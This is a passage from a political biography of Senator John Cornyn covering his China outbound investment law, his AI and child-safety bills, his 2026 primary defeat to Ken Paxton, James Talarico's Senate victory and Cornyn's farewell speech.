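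The main resistance came from House Republicans. In a letter that November, Patrick McHenry and six colleagues on the House Financial Services Committee (2023) argued that China, the world's largest exporter of capital, did not need American money, and that American venture investment there had fallen to a ten-year low. They thought Americans on the boards of Chinese companies gave the United States influence and information, and that Chinese citizens would take those seats if investors left. They preferred sanctions on specific military and surveillance companies, which would cut off revenue and technology as well as investment. Congress left Cornyn's amendment out of that year's defense bill.

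In *Outbound Investment Transparency*, a December floor speech, Cornyn (2024) took the opposite view and called American investment "the lifeblood of the Chinese economy". He cited $2.3 trillion in American holdings in Chinese companies at the end of 2020 and said that American investors accounted for 37% of the $110 billion that Chinese AI firms raised from 2015 to 2021. The 37% overstates their role, because the study behind it counted the full value of every deal in which an American took part. McHenry's evidence that investment was already falling is a fair reply to the older totals, but it does not address Cornyn's narrower point that a modest investment can bring valuable expertise. A second attempt to pass the rules failed that month, when Republicans replaced a long spending bill that contained them with a shorter one.

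In March 2025 Cornyn introduced the FIGHT China Act with Catherine Cortez Masto, a Nevada Democrat. The Senate added it to the defense bill by voice vote in October (LaRoss, 2025, *Senate passes investment, export control measures in defense bill*). House and Senate negotiators turned it into the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, which President Trump signed on December 18, 2025. The final law also authorized sanctions on certain Chinese companies, which was part of what McHenry's group had wanted. The chairman of the House committee on China thanked Andy Barr, who had signed the 2023 letter, and others for getting it passed.

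The act covers investment in China, including Hong Kong and Macau, as well as Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. It applies to the three technologies in Biden's order and adds high-performance computing, supercomputing and hypersonic systems, which travel at more than five times the speed of sound. The Treasury sorts technologies into two groups. Americans may not make covered investments in the more dangerous group. They may invest in the other group but must notify the Treasury within 30 days of completing the deal. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026) explains that the act has no case-by-case review like the one in the 2021 bill. Covered investments include joint ventures, which had been removed from FIRRMA after business opposition. Publicly traded shares are exempt, as are some investments through venture capital and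 private equity funds, so much of the $2.3 trillion that Cornyn cited falls outside the law. The act's provisions last seven years.

Congress left the technical definitions to the Treasury and gave it 450 days, until March 13, 2027, to write the rules. Biden's program remains in force in the meantime. It produced about 100 notifications in its first 21 months, according to the Treasury's proposed rules, *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations*, issued on October 22, 2026. In July the Treasury fined an American company $200,000 over a subsidiary's unreported $92,500 investment in a Chinese AI and robotics company.

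The proposal is stricter than the existing program, which bans some AI investments based on a system's purpose or the computing power used to train it and requires only notice for some others. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) explains that the new rules would ban covered investments in Chinese companies that develop any AI system. The ban would also cover much of biotechnology, including the development of medicines, although Congress had not named that sector in the act. Wiseman and Tang (2026), in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*, reported that the rules would apply only to investments above $50,000. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) calls the bans "uncharacteristically broad" for an administration that had mostly taken a relaxed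 approach to technology controls. The public can comment until December 7, 2026, and the Treasury can change the rules before making them final.

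## Artificial intelligence, primary defeat and departure, 2025–2026

Cornyn used the COINS Act to try to keep American investment out of Chinese AI. His domestic AI bills were narrower, covering how federal agencies manage the technology, how the military trains people to use it, and how criminals use it to make sexual images of children.

### Bills on artificial intelligence

In July 2023 Cornyn cosponsored the U.S. Senate's *AI Leadership To Enable Accountable Deployment Act* (2023), or AI LEAD Act, a bill by Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat who then chaired the homeland security committee. It called for chief AI officers, a council of those officers, and boards to govern agencies' use of AI. The committee approved it 10 to 2 on July 26, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

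The White House budget office then ordered much of this itself. By the time two House members introduced a companion bill in 2024, agencies already had instructions to name chief AI officers, as Government Executive (2024) reported. The bill would also have had the officers write plans for managing the risks of their agencies' AI systems. Its last recorded step in the Senate, according to Congress Docket's *AI LEAD Act* (2023), came on September 10, 2024, when Peters filed the committee's report, and it expired when that Congress ended in January 2025. The Trump administration kept the officers, so the bill's main idea survived without a law, although a later president could drop it. (A 2025 bill with the same short name, by Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, concerns lawsuits over harm from AI products.)

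Cornyn wrote one of the two bills called the GUARD Act, the Growing University AI for Defense Act. Trump signed it in December 2025 as part of the same defense law as the COINS Act. It allows the Defense Department to set up an AI institute at one of the six senior military colleges, which run large officer-training programs alongside ordinary degrees and include Texas A&M. *Pres. Trump Signs Cornyn Bill to Advance Defense Innovation & Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from Cornyn's office, describes an institute that would test ways of managing military data and making AI reliable. The idea came from Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan, and Cornyn said the law was "answering President Trump's call" and would help the country keep its "decision-making advantage over foreign adversaries".

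The other GUARD Act, the Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act, is a child safety bill by Hawley, a Missouri Republican. As introduced in October 2025, it would require chatbot companies to verify users' ages, bar minors from AI "companions" that simulate friendship or romance, and make chatbots tell users they are not human. Companies could face criminal fines for offering chatbots that draw minors into sexual conversations or encourage suicide.

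Cornyn backed the bill in the Judiciary Committee on April 30, 2026. In his office's *Cornyn Backs AI Guardrails to Prevent Child Abuse* (2026), he said it built on the work of states like Texas, which had been "on the front lines of combating abuse of children", and called for its "swift passage". PYMNTS reported that the committee advanced the bill unanimously.

He also singled out Angela Paxton, a Texas state senator, as "a tireless advocate for children". She had filed for divorce from Ken Paxton in July 2025, and Cornyn was due to face him in a runoff in 26 days. She had sponsored a Texas law on age checks in app stores, so there was a reason to praise her apart from the campaign. But his office put her name in the headline, which suggests that it was also thinking about the campaign.

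Ted Cruz, the other Texas senator, wrote a milder bill with Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat. The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, reported that it would limit chatbots for children under 13 rather than under 18, give parents access to chat logs and require no age checks. Under Hawley's bill, adults would also have to prove their age, because a company that has to keep out everyone under 18 must check the age of all its users.

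Cornyn's own child safety bills dealt with two stages in the making of abusive images. On July 22, 2025, he and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced the PROACTIV AI Data Act, which concerns the data used to train image generators. Developers collect enormous numbers of images from the internet, and these can include photographs of real abuse. *Cornyn, Kim Introduce Bill to Combat AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), published by Cornyn's office, quotes him as saying of abusers, "Technology companies are often unwittingly giving them the tools". The bill would encourage developers to find, remove and report known abuse images. The Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse from AI training* first calls this a requirement, but later explains that a federal standards agency would issue voluntary best practices.

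The second bill, the ENFORCE Act, concerns the people who make or share the images. In 2002 the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on computer-generated child pornography that involved no real children, and prosecutors have since relied on obscenity law for wholly synthetic images. In October 2025 Cornyn and three colleagues proposed that offenders who use generative AI should face the same statutory penalties as those who make or share other child pornography. Cornyn said that nobody who abuses children should escape "due to outdated laws" (Senator John Cornyn's office, *Cornyn, Blumenthal, Lee, Kennedy Introduce Bill to Prosecute AI-Generated CSAM*, 2025). The Senate passed the bill unanimously on December 16, and in January 2026 it was still waiting for a House vote.

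Cornyn's record is less clear on whether states should regulate AI at all. Trump's 2025 tax bill at first included a measure, originally a ten-year ban, to stop states from enforcing many of their own AI laws. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Cornyn voted with the majority, but this is little evidence of his own view, because the measure's fiercest opponents and Cruz, who had championed it until it was clear that it would fail, voted the same way.

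The question came up again when the White House proposed a single national standard to replace state AI laws. The Daily Signal's *Texas Lawmakers Demand GOP Fight for Stronger Child Protections Against AI* describes a letter in which Texas legislators asked Cornyn and Cruz to protect the states' powers over child safety online. They wanted the Senate version of the Kids Online Safety Act, which would give online platforms a legal duty to prevent harm to children. The House version dropped that duty and barred states from enforcing conflicting laws. Cornyn's praise in April for Texas's work is consistent with the legislators' view, but he could have praised the state's laws and still favored a national standard.

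None of these bills would set safety rules for the most capable AI models, address catastrophic risks from them, or govern the sale of advanced chips to China. The COINS Act covers investment, while chip sales fall under export controls. Cornyn's support for building chips in Texas does not show whether he would let American companies sell them to Chinese buyers.

### The 2026 primary

Ken Paxton, who had been attacking Cornyn in public since 2022, entered the Senate race in April 2025. He argued that Cornyn was not conservative enough, citing Cornyn's support for military aid to Ukraine, his position on legal status for immigrants brought to the country illegally as children, and above all the 2022 gun law. Trump had called Cornyn a "hopeless" Republican in name only over that law, and Paxton's campaign used the insult in its advertisements.

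Cornyn made Paxton's character an issue in the campaign. The Republican-controlled Texas House had impeached Paxton in 2023 over allegations of corruption, and the state senate had acquitted him. Paxton led early polls of Republican voters, but in general-election polls he did worse than Cornyn against possible Democratic opponents and sometimes trailed them. Senate Republican leaders used those general-election polls to press Trump to endorse Cornyn. In June 2025 Cornyn told the Wall Street Journal that he might step aside for a stronger candidate who could beat Paxton, then quickly said he was staying in. Wesley Hunt, a Houston congressman, joined the race that fall, which made a runoff more likely.

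All three men wanted Trump's endorsement, and for months Trump said he supported all of them. Cornyn, who had said in 2023 that Trump's time had passed, now presented his legislative work as service to Trump's agenda. In his office's *Cornyn Highlights Bills Signed into Law in 2025* (2026), he looked forward to Republicans working "hand-in-glove with President Trump". The list included $13.5 billion to repay states such as Texas for border security, the AI institute from Trump's action plan and a law that confirmed Trump's renaming of a wildlife refuge near Houston. On the day Cornyn endorsed Hawley's chatbot bill, his office also announced a bill to bar foreigners from entering the country to give birth.

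All three candidates also appealed to hostility toward Muslims in their advertising or official work. Cornyn and Paxton both targeted EPIC City, a development that members of a mosque had planned northeast of Dallas. Cornyn asked the Justice Department to investigate it, and the department did so, closing the case in June 2025 without bringing charges.

Cornyn had far more money than his rivals and spent much of it attacking Paxton. Thune and Rick Scott, who had both run against him for Republican leader, endorsed him, as did at least 14 other sitting senators. Cruz, who had endorsed him in 2020, stayed neutral. In the March 3 primary, Cornyn finished slightly ahead but well short of a majority, and Hunt, who had come third, endorsed Paxton. Trump also endorsed Paxton on May 19, a week before the runoff, which Paxton won easily.

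| | March 3 primary | May 26 runoff | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cornyn | 910,382 (42.0%) | 503,438 (36.2%) | −406,944 |
| Paxton | 878,564 (40.5%) | 888,196 (63.8%) | +9,632 |
| Other candidates | about 380,000 (17.5%) | none | |

Paxton's share of the vote rose by 23 points, but his vote count rose by only about 1%, while Cornyn's fell by almost 45%. If Cornyn had kept his March total, he would have beaten Paxton by 22,186 votes.

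At least 406,944 people who voted for Cornyn in March did not vote for him again in May, but the totals don't show how many switched to Paxton and how many stayed away. Paxton's supporters may have returned while Cornyn's stayed home, but other explanations also fit the totals. If 200,000 of Paxton's March voters had skipped the runoff, for example, he would have needed about 210,000 new supporters to reach his May total. They could have been people who voted for Cornyn or Hunt in March, or Texans who had not voted in either party's primary, who could also vote in the runoff.

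The same problem makes it hard to measure the effect of Trump's endorsement. Many observers thought it was decisive, and Cornyn, who had spent a year proving his loyalty to Trump, could not easily argue that the endorsement did not matter. But Paxton already had Hunt's support, and turnout usually drops in runoffs, as it did here, from almost 2.17 million voters in March to about 1.39 million in May.

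In the primary, Paxton attacked Cornyn's record on guns, immigration and Ukraine, and Cornyn attacked Paxton's conduct. Technology and China were not among the main disputes. Cornyn's work on them had taken up much of his last decade in the Senate, but it did not prevent his defeat and did him little visible harm. In June and July, after he had lost, he made his fullest case for the chips laws as a way to win the AI race.

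Cornyn was the first sitting senator from Texas since 1970 to lose his party's nomination. Fox described an emotional concession speech in which Cornyn looked back on 18 consecutive campaign victories, quoted Theodore Roosevelt's "Man in the Arena" passage and promised to keep serving Texans for the rest of his term.

### Talarico's victory

James Talarico, a state representative, had won the Democratic nomination in March with 52.4% of the vote against Jasmine Crockett, a congresswoman from Dallas. Talarico raised more than $146 million. Paxton relied mainly on outside groups backed by Elon Musk, which spent more than $200 million. The race became the most expensive in Senate history. Talarico led narrowly in polls and won 55.1% to 43.0% on November 3, becoming the first Democrat to win a Senate election in Texas since 1988.

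Cornyn said he had sought another term largely to keep Paxton out of the seat, and that Talarico had done this after he himself had failed. Asked in an interview whether he had voted for the Republican nominee, he replied, "Absolutely not." Radcliffe (2026), in *As James Talarico Takes Office, John Cornyn Worries GOP Lost Its Way*, reported that Cornyn called Talarico's campaign "flawless" and had met him to discuss the handover. Cornyn also wrote in the Wall Street Journal about the Republican losses, and he has repeatedly argued that his party helped Talarico win by nominating Paxton.

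Early polls showed Paxton as the weaker candidate, which supports Cornyn, but the other results that night count against him. Democrats also took every other statewide office on the Texas ballot from the Republicans. An unpopular Senate nominee may have hurt the rest of the ticket, but a defeat that broad suggests that Cornyn would have been in trouble too and might also have lost, though by less than 12 points.

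### The last months in the Senate

After the runoff, Cornyn no longer needed Trump's support, and he withheld some of his remaining votes to press for the release of funds for the border and HIV/AIDS.

Cornyn also blocked one of Trump's judicial nominees. Trump nominated T. Elliot Gaiser, who led the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, to a federal trial court in Dallas. By custom, the Judiciary Committee does not advance a trial court nominee until both home-state senators return a form called a blue slip, and Cornyn refused to return his. He said the judgeship was "a lifetime job" and complained that the White House had not consulted him, that Gaiser was not a Texan and had no trial experience, and that the state's bipartisan screening committee had not evaluated him.

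Cruz supported Gaiser, whose background review was already complete. He argued that no other candidate could realistically be confirmed before the Democrats took control of the Senate in January. Cruz was probably right about the timing, and Cornyn, who had spent years helping to put conservatives on the courts, was accepting a real setback for his party. The two Texans confronted each other publicly over Gaiser.

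Cornyn gave his farewell speech on December 3. "Winning a majority doesn't mean you can stop persuading others", he told the Senate, and he urged Democrats not to abolish the filibuster, which in practice requires 60 votes to pass most bills. He argued that it was hard to pass a law "by design", so that federal law would not change completely after every election. The 2022 gun law is a good example of what he meant. But as whip he had used the budget procedure that gets around the 60-vote rule to try to repeal the Affordable Care Act and to help pass the 2017 tax cuts.

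Cornyn was proud of helping to confirm three of Trump's Supreme Court nominees but critical of Trump's handling of foreign policy and immigration, according to Schneider's *Sen. John Cornyn uses farewell speech to defend legacy, indirectly criticizing Trump* (2026). He still rejected open borders, but he condemned the idea of defining citizenship by "someone's DNA" as un-American. Talking Points Memo's *The Ballad of John Cornyn* (2026) takes that as a reply to Vice President JD Vance, whom Cornyn did not name. Vance had argued that people whose ancestors fought in the Civil War had a stronger claim to the country than those who questioned their belonging.

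Cornyn added that Texans "completely reject racism and ethnonationalism". His bill on foreigners who come to the US to give birth does not contradict that statement, because it concerns how people enter the country rather than their ancestry. His campaign against EPIC City is harder to reconcile with that statement.

In the speech, Cornyn also called the Chinese Communist Party the "single most serious threat to world peace today", according to *John Cornyn Quotes Sam Houston's Famous Creed* (2026), an article from the Lubbock radio station FMX 94.5. He wanted allies to carry more of the burden of defense and the United States to deter wars before they began. The article paraphrases him as calling for cooperation with America's "adversaries" amid the AI race. That would be a remarkable reversal for the author of the COINS Act, but the article also names Paxton as the next senator, so its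 paraphrase is poor evidence of one.

The motto he quoted, "Do right, and risk the consequences," came from Sam Houston, who represented Texas in the Senate before the Civil War. Brandon Rottinghaus, a political scientist at the University of Houston, told Radcliffe that Cornyn's exit marked the end of the Texas Republican establishment of the Bush era. He thought the defeat showed that "fealty to ideology" now counted for more than loyalty to institutions. Cornyn had a consistently conservative voting record, however, so ideology may be the wrong word. The gun law and his past doubts about Trump set him apart from Paxton more clearly than any general difference in ideology.

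Cornyn, who is 74, expects to return to Texas full time and keep working on national security policy. He has discussed joining think tanks and teaching at the Clements Center for National Security at the University of Texas at Austin.
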